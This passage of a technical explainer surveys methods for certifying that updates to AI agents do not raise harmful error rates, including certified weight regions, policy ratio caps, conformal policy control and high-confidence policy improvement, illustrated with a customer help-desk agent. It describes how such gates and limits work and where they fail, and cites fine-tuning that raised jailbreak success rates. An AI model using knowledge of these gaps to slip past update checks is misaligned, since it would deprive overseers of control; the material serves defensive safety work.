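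### What the experiments found

The closest earlier method is InterContiNet, which Wołczyk and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts with a wide range for every weight and shrinks the ranges until the accuracy meets a threshold, so it finds a safe box but does not search for the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with InterContiNet, plain training, and two standard defences against forgetting. One, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The other, learning without forgetting, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs.

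The first test split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. A small network learned the tasks in order, over 100 runs. In the hardest setting, where the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen, the certified method was competitive with the others. When the network had to sort odd digits from even ones, the certified method kept more of its accuracy on the first task. InterContiNet also gives guarantees, but its parameter ranges tended to collapse. On two MNIST tasks, the certified method took about 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for plain training.

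On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the researchers trained a standard image network on the first task and then updated only its final part. The certified method was again competitive. It was consistently more accurate than the baselines at telling animals from vehicles, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy they actually reached. All the methods performed poorly when the number of classes kept growing.

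The tests with language models are closer to the help desk example. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a single layer on top of each of five models that turn text into lists of numbers, using one dataset to teach it to detect hate speech, and computed a safe region for that layer. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. Staying within the region sometimes meant slightly lower accuracy on the new data, and the guaranteed accuracy on the old data stayed well above trivial levels. A classifier of English reviews, updated for other languages, did about as well as one trained with EWC and occasionally better.

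The language models in these experiments never changed. The certificates cover one layer of a few thousand weights, so they are not evidence that anyone can certify the retraining of a whole language model. They do suggest that if the help desk uses a small classifier on top of a frozen model to decide which refund requests go to a person, the company could let that classifier learn every week inside a certified box.

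### Why certified regions are small

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. Suppose a unit's value lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and a later layer subtracts that value from a copy of itself. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Errors like this grow through the layers, and the ranges of the early weights contribute most of them. The search therefore keeps the early layers almost frozen. The basic method also requires activation functions that never fall as their input rises, and many current language models don't use such functions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues believe there are ways around this requirement.

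A small region may leave the model no room to learn. In the hardest MNIST setting, a model confined to the basic certified box averaged only 20% accuracy on the next task. The researchers then used a few examples of that task to find the weights it would need, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. Without examples of the future task, the best average was 39%. A help desk can collect examples for a product it plans to launch, but not for kinds of tickets it didn't foresee.

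### Certified behaviour in simulated worlds

The same idea works for agents that act in a series of steps. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The method needs a function that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to harm. The agent counts as safe if its preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

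The proof relies on a lower bound on the total probability the agent gives to safe actions. If k of the available actions in a state are safe and their total probability is above k/(k+1), the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(k+1). The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the agent's most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75%. Anisimov and colleagues compute a box of weights in which this condition holds in every such state, and they clip the weights back into the box after each training step.

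The method was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent first learned one lake and then adapted to another with the holes in different places. The results are averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid.

| Method | Risky states handled safely, old lake | Safe journeys, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
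| No update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the other test, an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. With SafeAdapt, every choice the agent made on the old task stayed safe, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain training. A help desk agent could likewise keep refusing bad refunds but forget how to solve half its tickets.

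The certificate also covers only the old lake, so the agent could still walk into a hole in the new one. The proof requires a finite list of states, a correct label for every dangerous action, and an agent that always takes its preferred action. But help-desk tickets don't come in a finite list, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

The same three researchers, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, presented a successor, CertAlign, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They report that, of the methods they compared, only CertAlign preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice while leaving room to learn. Proofs are harder for Lunar Lander because positions and speeds vary continuously,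 so a guarantee has to rest on a grid or a sample of states rather than a complete list.

### A confidence band over nearby updates

*On Local Population-Risk Certificates* (2026) constructs a confidence band for the change in true risk, also called population risk, that an update would cause. For every update u in a neighbourhood of the incumbent parameters θ, the band gives a lower and an upper limit on R(θ + u) − R(θ), and it holds for all these updates at once. The gate adopts an update only if the upper limit is zero or less.

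Because the band covers every nearby update at once, the company can pick the update it likes best and judge it on the same data. In an ordinary test, reusing the data this way would bias the result in favour of the chosen update.

Using the upper end can greatly reduce the chance of releasing a harmful update. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update lowers quality by 0.20, the company tolerates a loss of 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks updates only when the data clearly show harm would release the update about 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence of acceptable quality would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

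A simplified calculation shows why it helps to stay near the incumbent. Suppose the company considers m updates, none of which changes the loss on any ticket by more than c. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

c √( 2 ln(m/α) / n )

for all m updates together. If small updates change the loss only a little, c is small and so is the margin. This works for a graded loss, such as the probability that the agent gives to a harmful action. It fails for a yes-or-no loss, because even a tiny update can turn a correct refund into a wrong one. A band over a continuous neighbourhood needs a further argument, since it contains infinitely many updates.

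With 20 updates, 1,000 tickets, α = 0.05 and c = 0.05, the help desk's margin is about 0.55 percentage points. If the incumbent's average graded loss is 0.5%, even an update that removed all the harm in the sample would improve on it by only 0.5 points, so the gate would reject all 20. With c = 0.01, the margin falls to 0.11 points, and an update that cut the loss from 0.5% to 0.38% would pass. Requiring no increase keeps risk from rising gradually, but when harm is already rare, the gate may reject nearly every update. The company could allow a small increase instead, but the allowed increases would add up over the weeks.

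### Projection without a proof

Some methods for large language models resemble these certificates but come with much weaker guarantees. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to train models to be safer without making them less capable. They measure the gradients of several tests of general ability, the directions in weight space that change the test scores fastest, and remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions.

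In the two-weight model, protecting the second request means removing the part of the update that lies along (1, −1). The proposed update (−0.9, +0.3) becomes (−0.3, −0.3), and the new weights are (1.7, 0.7). The second request still scores 1, compared with 0.3 under the box, while the unprotected first request drops from 3 to 2.4. The protection is exact because the gradient in this model is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the weights move, so the protection is only approximate and weakens with every step.

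Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the projection to the same training raised their measure of average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% on one model and from 19.74% to 32.98% on the other. No certified region has reached that scale, but they state that their method gives no global guarantee. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found in its experiments that first-order estimates, the kind this projection relies on, captured little of the actual forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. Second-order estimates, which also account for curvature, did better at the start of training.

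Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define a region of safe updates using a second-order estimate of the loss of alignment, ½uᵀFu. Here u is the update and F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's aligned behaviour is to each direction. Limiting this estimate gives an ellipsoid of safe updates, longest in the directions to which aligned behaviour is least sensitive. The ellipsoid resembles a locally invariant domain, but its reliability depends on the approximation, which usually gets worse as updates get larger.

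Peng and colleagues had earlier measured safe regions by experiment. They found that safety-trained models sit in a "safety basin", a connected region of weights outside which safety drops sharply. They mapped the basin by moving the weights in random directions and testing how often attacks succeeded. But training doesn't move weights at random. In the experiments on implicit adversariality, random changes caused almost no forgetting, while learning a new task caused a great deal. A basin that looks wide in random tests can therefore be narrow in the direction that training takes.

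Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, try to stay in the basin by choosing the training examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 harmless examples. When they picked the examples with the largest gradients, the success rate of attacks rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. When they picked examples with moderate gradients, it rose to 5.8%, which is still almost three times the original rate. These methods can produce better candidates, but the gate should treat those candidates like any others.

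### Properties nobody specified

Even a sound proof covers only the harms that the company chose to count, and it assumes that everything outside the weights stays fixed. But the model reads the agent's notes and standing instructions with each ticket, so a box certified with last month's notes doesn't cover the same tickets with this month's notes. The help desk would have to freeze the notes while it updates the weights, or certify the box again whenever the notes change.

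One way to catch an update's unforeseen effects is to state what it should change and then check that nothing else changed. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives a statistical test for this. The test compares the old and new versions on inputs outside the declared scope and puts an upper bound on the share where they behave differently. It doesn't require labelling answers as right or wrong. If the versions agree on every input, 451 inputs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of behaviours outside the scope have changed. If 1% have actually changed, showing this takes about 3,600 inputs.

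For an update about faulty kettles, the help desk could run both versions on a week's other tickets and compare what they do. It would have to control the agent's randomness, since the same version can answer the same ticket differently twice. It would also have to limit changes to less than 2% of those tickets. If 2% changed and every change was a harmful error, the overall rate of harmful errors would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%, above the 2% tolerance. A limit of 1.5% would keep the rate within tolerance even if every change was harmful.

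## Limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one

A certified box limits a model's weights in order to limit its behaviour. A company can also limit the behaviour directly, by capping how much more likely the candidate is than a baseline policy to take each action. This works for changes to notes and instructions as well as weights, as long as the company can work out how likely each version is to take a given action.

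### The basic bound

A policy assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action a in each situation x. At the help desk, x is a ticket and a might be "issue a refund without checking the order". Let π₀ be the baseline policy, p(x) the chance that the next ticket is x, and ℓ(x, a) the loss from taking action a on it. Suppose the candidate never takes an action more than c times as often as the baseline would on the same ticket:

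π(a|x) ≤ c · π₀(a|x).

The candidate's risk is its loss averaged over tickets and actions, so

R(π) = Σ p(x) π(a|x) ℓ(x, a) ≤ Σ p(x) c π₀(a|x) ℓ(x, a) = c · R(π₀).

The baseline makes a harmful error on 0.5% of tickets, so a cap of c = 4 keeps the candidate's rate at or below 2%. The bound assumes that losses are never negative, that both policies receive the same mix of tickets, and that an action does the same harm whichever policy takes it.

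The company doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, but as a result the cap restrains good actions too. If the baseline gives the best reply to some kind of ticket only 5% of the time, a cap of 4 limits the candidate to giving it 20% of the time. The bound is also nearly useless for common failures. The baseline leaves 20% of tickets unsolved, so the same cap would allow the candidate to leave 80% unsolved.

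A cap on the ratio at each step compounds over a sequence of steps. An agent may take 20 steps to handle one ticket, such as looking up the order, reading company policy and writing to the customer. The ratio for the whole sequence is the product of the ratios for the steps, because the responses of customers and tools have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel out. A cap of 1.1 per step therefore allows a total factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and harmful errors on up to 3.4% of tickets. To limit the total factor to 4, the company would need a cap of about 1.07 per step.

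The same arithmetic applies to a series of updates. If each weekly candidate may take an action up to 1.1 times as often as its predecessor, the candidate in week 15 may take it more than 4 times as often as the original version. The company therefore has to measure this limit, too, from one fixed version.

### Small steps in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning met a similar problem when they tried to improve a policy using data from the old one. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes the two policies:

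π_new = (1 − q) π_old + q π′.

At each decision, the agent follows the proposed policy π′ with probability q and the old policy otherwise. Let η be a policy's expected total reward, with each later step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. Let L be the reward that the company would predict if the new policy met the same situations as the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restate Kakade and Langford's bound in a simplified form:

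η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγq² / (1 − γ)².

Here ε measures how much better or worse π′ can do than the old policy, on average, in any one situation. The prediction fails only when the agent departs from the old policy, reaches an unfamiliar situation, and departs again there. Each departure has probability q, so the penalty is proportional to q². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the penalty is 1.8 at q = 0.1 but only 0.018 at q = 0.01. As q shrinks, the penalty falls faster than the predicted gain, so a small enough step guarantees an improvement if π′ is better on average.

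The help desk could use the mixture directly by sending a random share of tickets to the candidate. If it knew nothing about the candidate and assumed that every reply might be harmful, it could send about 1.5% of tickets and stay within its 2% tolerance. This limit holds even if the candidate takes actions that the baseline never takes, but the company won't learn much from 15 tickets a week. Each repeated mixing also adds another old policy that the agent has to keep running. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) traces the word "conservative" to this accumulating mixture.

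Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any new policy, not only mixtures. They replaced q with the total variation distance between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities) in the situation where it is largest. They also gave a version using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. But the penalty is severe, with a coefficient of 39,600 times ε at γ = 0.99, where ε is now the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action.

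Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead limits the KL divergence averaged over situations, which they call a heuristic. The algorithm usually improved its policies on simulated robots and Atari games, but the proof that every step is an improvement no longer applies. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves a weaker result, that limiting the average divergence also limits how much worse a step can make the policy.

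Developers of language models still build on this work. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) both derive training methods from the 2015 bound. Those methods aim to increase reward, but the bound also holds for costs, so a company could apply it to harmful errors. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) states it for a general quantity, which covers both cases.

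For the help desk, though, a limit on average divergence is a poor substitute for a cap on the ratio. A cap of 4 keeps the candidate's KL divergence from the baseline below ln 4, or about 1.39. But a limit on divergence doesn't cap the ratio, because the average can stay small when nearly all the change falls on a few rare and dangerous actions. A candidate that differs only in raising harmful errors from 0.5% to 2% has a divergence of about 0.013, and a limit of 0.05 would let the rate reach about 4%.

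### Copying the baseline where records are thin

A new policy can also stay close to a baseline by departing from it only where there are enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts how often each action appears in each situation in a fixed set of records. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has done best.

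Suppose the records contain 100 tickets about damaged kettles. The baseline sent a replacement on 60, gave a refund on 35 and offered store credit on 5. With a minimum of N = 10 records per action, store credit has too few, so the new policy keeps offering it 5% of the time even if all five customers were satisfied. The other 95% of the time, it chooses whichever of replacement and refund worked better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that lets the new policy drop a rare action that looks bad, but doesn't let it take a rare action more often than the baseline did.

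The 2017 theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin. The proof covers the version that copies the baseline exactly, but the variant did better in experiments. The margin is small only if N is large enough. The 2019 experiments used N = 10 because it was the best compromise in practice, but ten is too few to rule out frequent harmful errors, as with the ten kettle complaints. Counting also requires situations that recur. A help desk could group its tickets by kind, but the calculation would then treat all tickets of a kind as the same.

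### Estimating a candidate's risk from old records

Importance weighting lets the company estimate a candidate's risk without showing it to a single customer. The company takes the baseline's past tickets and multiplies each loss by the ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). An error that the candidate would make twice as often counts double. The average is right in expectation because π₀ cancels:

Σ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] · ℓ(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) · ℓ(x, a).

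Suppose the baseline made 5 harmful errors on 1,000 tickets. Three were refunds issued without an order check, an error the candidate would make twice as often, and two were leaked addresses, which it would leak half as often. The candidate's estimated harmful error rate is (3 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/1,000, or 0.7%.

Large ratios make such estimates unreliable. A single recorded error with a ratio of 100 adds ten percentage points, and if that error is missing from the records, the estimate leaves out that risk. Capping the ratio limits this problem, but the company still has to choose the cap. Testing fifty caps and picking the loosest that seems to pass would favour lucky estimates, just like picking the best of twenty candidates on the same tickets.

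### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use data to choose a setting and account for having chosen it from that data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that becomes more cautious as a setting λ rises. For example, if the help-desk agent passes a ticket to staff whenever its confidence is below λ, raising λ can remove the agent's harmful errors but never add one.

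Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n past tickets and B the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

With 1,000 tickets and a tolerance of 2%, a setting passes if it produces at most 19 harmful errors, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.02.

The proof adds the next ticket to the list and assumes that the tickets are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next ticket is then equally likely to be any of the 1,001. If the company could see all 1,001 losses, it could choose the smallest λ that kept their average within 2%, and the expected loss on the next ticket would be that average. The company can't see the last loss, so it assumes the worst value, B. This can only raise λ, and a higher λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss on the next ticket is at most τ.

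Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each using 1,000 images for calibration, the average miss rate was 9.87%, close to the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits probably exceeded 10%, though some of the variation comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

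The 19 errors allowed at the help desk are another example. The exact calculation used for certified regions allowed only 12 errors in 1,000, because it limits the true error rate with 95% confidence. With 19 errors, its upper limit on that rate is about 2.8%. Conformal risk control allows more errors because it guarantees only that the risk is acceptable on average over all the samples the company might have drawn.

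The proof fails if raising λ can sometimes increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the risk can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the tolerance. One remedy is to replace each ticket's loss at λ with its highest loss at any setting at least as cautious. That restores the guarantee but leaves some of the tolerance unused when losses fluctuate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss instead, which gives a lower risk curve. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), by Angelopoulos, shows that the original proof really depends on stability, which is how little the chosen setting changes when one record changes.

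### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas to choose the cap on a policy. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose true risk is at most τ, and a candidate policy π, which developers may have trained in any way. The company must be able to compute the probability that each policy gives to an action.

The method limits the candidate's probability for each action to β times the safe policy's, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

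π_β(a|x) = min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ) / ψ,

where ψ is the total before rescaling. The table works this out for a ticket about a damaged kettle, with β = 2.

| Reply | Safe policy | Candidate | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a replacement | 70% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Refund after checking the order | 29% | 60% | 58% | 72.5% |
| Refund without checking | 1% | 20% | 2% | 2.5% |

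The capped probabilities add up to 0.8, so ψ = 0.8 and the real cap is β/ψ = 2.5. The agent refunds without checking 2.5 times as often as the safe policy, although β is 2. A company that set β = 4 to get the basic bound would instead get a real cap of about 4.8 here, which allows harmful errors on up to 2.4% of tickets. Setting β = 0.25 reproduces the safe policy exactly, with a real cap of 1.

To choose β, the company uses past tickets whose outcomes it knows. For each possible β, it gives ticket i a weight wᵢ, which is the probability of the recorded action under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policies that produced the records. It then adds an imaginary next ticket with the worst loss, B, and the largest possible weight, w_max. The value of β passes if

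(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ τ.

The search starts with the smallest β and works upwards. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last value that passed, even if some larger β would also have passed.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 tickets with 5 harmful errors, and the weights add up to about 1,000. If the candidate would take all five harmful actions as often as the cap allows, each has a weight of c, the real cap. The test requires 6c/(1,000 + c) ≤ 0.02, so c can be at most about 3.3. If the candidate would take those five actions as often as the safe policy did, each has a weight of 1, and c can go up to about 15. The records therefore allow a much looser cap than the basic bound does when the candidate changes behavior where nothing has gone wrong.

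If no value of β passes, the safe policy stays in use. With a tolerance of 2%, no value can pass until there are at least 49 records, even if none of them contains an error.

A language model has too many possible replies for the company to calculate ψ for each ticket by adding them up. Instead, the agent drafts a reply from the candidate, keeps it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π), and otherwise drafts another. In the kettle example, it keeps 80% of drafts. A tighter cap usually means more drafts and so more computing time, but the company doesn't have to retrain the model.

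Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record is swapped for another. Earlier methods need assumptions about how the world's losses vary with the setting. Here the setting affects only the agent's own policy, whose probabilities can't change faster, in relative terms, than β does.

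The extra term matters when harm is rare. In the example where c was 3.3, a sixth harmful error in the records would lower c to about 2.9, a change of 17%. If a swap had that effect one time in fifty, ε would be about 0.0033 and the help desk's guaranteed limit would be about 2.3% instead of 2%. The company could compensate by aiming for about 1.7%.

The software also makes two reasonable approximations that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem uses exact weights, which require a sum over every possible ordering of the records, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture. They also estimate w_max from samples.

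### What the experiments found

The medical experiment used a generalized form of conformal risk control and did not cap a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions from four collections. The system split each answer into claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false.

This loss can rise as the filter gets stricter. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from 25% to 33%. Over 25 random splits and 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the average false share at or below the target. It kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false, so the result shows control over the share of claims it labeled false, not over medical accuracy.

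In the active-learning experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets: robot-arm movements (8,192 records), aircraft-wing noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The researchers marked some records as off limits, mostly unusual ones that a program would tend to choose if it selected records by uncertainty. The capped policy met the target of choosing off-limits records at most 20% of the time and still reduced prediction error. In some cases it predicted better than the uncapped policy. One likely reason is that the researchers had added noise to the labels of off-limits records, so avoiding them improved the training data.

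The sequence-optimisation experiment is closest to a learning agent. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols, and the researchers retrained it repeatedly on the results. The task imitates the design of biological molecules, where many sequences are impossible to make. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals eventually exceeded 80%. The cap kept that share under control, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones.

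In a further test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the researchers aimed for at most 40% violations. The capped method stayed well below that, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings they tried.

The policy-capping experiments are encouraging, but they used tolerances of 20%, 40% and 60%, far above 2%. When harm is that common, calibration records contain many examples of it. None of these experiments shows how well the method works when 1,000 records contain only five harmful errors.

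### Where the guarantee is weak

Conformal Policy Control's guarantee holds only on average, over tickets and over possible sets of calibration records. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* makes the same qualification for conformal risk control in general. The average error rate can stay low even when the rate for one kind of ticket is high. Suppose kettle complaints are 1% of traffic and the safe policy makes harmful errors on 0.5% of them. With a real cap of 15, the new policy could make harmful errors on up to 7.5% of them, which would raise the help desk's overall rate by only 0.07 points.

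The basic bound is better in this respect because it holds for each kind of ticket separately. With a fixed cap of 4, harmful errors on kettle complaints could reach at most 2%. The cap would also have limited the effect of the note that told the agent to refund kettle customers without looking up the order. If the baseline skips that lookup on 1% of kettle tickets, the candidate could skip it on at most 4%. A company could combine the two approaches by calibrating the cap but never letting it exceed 4. If it also wants protection against an unlucky set of records, it needs a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, as in high-confidence policy improvement. Conservative bandit methods instead limit the total shortfall against the baseline over time.

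A ratio cap rules out any action the baseline never takes, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the baseline has no tool for booking a courier, the candidate can't book one either, however useful that would be. To allow it, the company would first have to add the action to the baseline, for example with staff approving each use, and record the results.

Long replies cause the opposite difficulty. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the ratio is rarely infinite, but it can be huge for harmless reasons. If the candidate makes each of the 200 words in a reply just 2% more likely, the ratio for the whole reply is about 52. Under a cap on whole replies, differences in wording would use up most of the allowed change. It makes more sense to cap the ratio only for actions with consequences, such as refunds and address disclosures. The company would then have to estimate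 how often each version takes those actions, perhaps by running both many times on the same ticket. Repeated runs might be the only option if an outside vendor supplies the model and doesn't reveal its probabilities.

All of these methods depend on the baseline's risk. Five errors in 1,000 tickets are compatible with a true rate of 1.05%, in which case a cap of 4 would allow 4.2%. To keep the candidate below 2% with 95% confidence, the company would need a cap of about 1.9. Calibration avoids multiplying an assumed rate, but it relies on correct records. If staff discover only half of the harmful errors, a calibrated limit of 2% allows a true rate of 4%.

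The baseline's risk can change as customers adapt to the agent, and Prinster and colleagues say that the company may then have to recalibrate. Their method also allows the company to use the previous week's capped policy as the reference instead of the original safe policy. This keeps the reference recent, but the caps then multiply from week to week, leaving the calibration records as the only safeguard against slow drift.

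The help desk can keep the original baseline and still check it by sending it a random 10% of tickets every week. After ten weeks, the company would have 1,000 new records, enough to detect a rise in the baseline's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, but not from 0.5% to 0.7%.

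## Testing a candidate update on fresh evidence

Capping how far a candidate departs from the baseline limits the harm it can do, but doesn't show whether it is better than the incumbent. To find out, the company has to try the candidate on tickets. How reliable the results are depends mostly on which tickets it uses and what it decides before seeing them.

### One adoption decision

Suppose a parcel carrier goes on strike and customers start asking about late deliveries. The agent proposes twenty versions of a note on how to handle these tickets. The permission allows notes about delivery delays, so all twenty are eligible.

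The company first screens them by replaying 200 old tickets with each version and picking the one that solves the most. It can use any screening method, because the guarantee won't depend on this step. It then freezes the text of the chosen note, the language model and its settings, the definitions of a solved ticket and a harmful error, the statistical test, and the test's error probability. If anyone edits the note after this point, the company has a new candidate and must start again.

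The company collects its confirmation data only now, from the next 1,000 tickets to arrive. The incumbent answers the customers, while the candidate works on the same tickets in a copy of the system where refunds and emails have no effect. Staff grade both sets of replies without knowing which version wrote them.

The company adopts the candidate if it passes two tests and otherwise keeps the incumbent. The first tests whether its rate of harmful errors is below 2%, which the exact calculation supports if the candidate makes at most 12 such errors in 1,000 tickets. The second tests whether it solves more tickets than the incumbent.

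A candidate must pass both tests, each with a 5% error probability, so the chance of falsely accepting it is at most 5%. The two probabilities don't add, because a candidate that is too harmful is accepted only if it passes the harm test by luck, and one that is no better than the incumbent only if it passes the other test by luck. The help desk's permission allows 5% across all ten updates together, so a single test would really get a smaller share, but 5% keeps the examples simple.

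Customers never see the candidate's replies in this dry run, so the company has to guess how each conversation would have continued. A live trial would show how customers actually respond, but an untested candidate can safely take only about 15 tickets a week. It makes sense to do the dry run first, then start a live trial and expand it as the evidence on harm improves.

### Why the winning score is too high

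Suppose that none of the twenty notes helps, so every version solves 80% of tickets in the long run. On 200 tickets, a version's score typically varies by about 2.8 points in either direction. If the twenty scores varied independently, the best of them would average about 85%, and the company would see a false improvement of about five points. Since the versions are tested on the same tickets and behave mostly alike, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the overestimate is probably smaller. On fresh tickets, the winner would solve about 80%.

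Agents often learn from the tickets they got wrong, but testing an update only on those tickets can also make it look better than it is. A language model can answer the same ticket differently each time, so some of the failures were bad luck. Suppose the current version failed 200 of 1,000 tickets and would solve 50 of them on a second try. If the company replays only the failures, an unchanged agent appears to gain five percentage points. The same agent would also fail about 50 of the tickets it had solved before, but the replay leaves those out. The company avoids this error by doing fresh runs of both versions on both the failed and the solved tickets.

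### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a learning algorithm that separates choosing a policy from testing it. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability, α, and the algorithm is designed to keep the probability of returning a policy below that minimum to at most α.

The algorithm splits records of past behaviour into a search set (one fifth) and a test set (four fifths). It uses the search set to pick a single policy that is predicted to perform well and pass the test. It then estimates that policy's performance from the test set by importance weighting and calculates a lower confidence limit. If the limit is at or above the required minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use.

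Thomas and colleagues explain the split using the example of a search over two policies. If the algorithm tests both on the same records and returns one that passes, each has up to an α chance of passing wrongly, so the total error can reach 2α, and real searches consider far more than two policies.

The experiments compared three ways of calculating the lower limit. A concentration inequality, related to Hoeffding's, needs no assumption about the shape of the data. A t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. The permitted error rate was 5%. In 100,000 trials on skewed artificial data, the concentration inequality never gave a false limit, while the bootstrap did so about 5% of the time. The concentration inequality's extra caution means it needs more data. On Mountain Car, a standard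 simulation in which an underpowered car has to escape a valley, it needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement, or 400 when the search limited how far the new policy could move from the old one. The bootstrap could approve improvements with as few as 50.

The algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car runs and never did so on the other two tasks, a small grid and a simulated advertising problem built on real data. This version of the algorithm runs repeatedly and reuses old test records in later rounds. By the second round, those records have influenced which candidate it proposes, so the strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bias is small. The error rates support their argument on these tasks, but a help desk that reused its confirmation tickets every week for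 a year would be relying on it much more heavily.

The original paper also set too low a bound on the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected it from 2α to kα in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Over ten weekly tests at α = 5%, the corrected bound is 50%.

Old records give imprecise estimates for agents that take many steps. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out that the variance of importance-weighted estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the squared ratio between the two policies' action probabilities averages 1.2 at each step. Over 20 steps it averages 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so 1,000 old records give an estimate only about as precise as 26 fresh ones would. To avoid this problem, the help desk's gate runs the candidate on fresh tickets.

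### Returning no solution

In 2019, Philip Thomas and another group of coauthors generalised the idea in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in *Science*. They called the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user describes each kind of bad behaviour with a function g that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. For data D, the algorithm a must then satisfy

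P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

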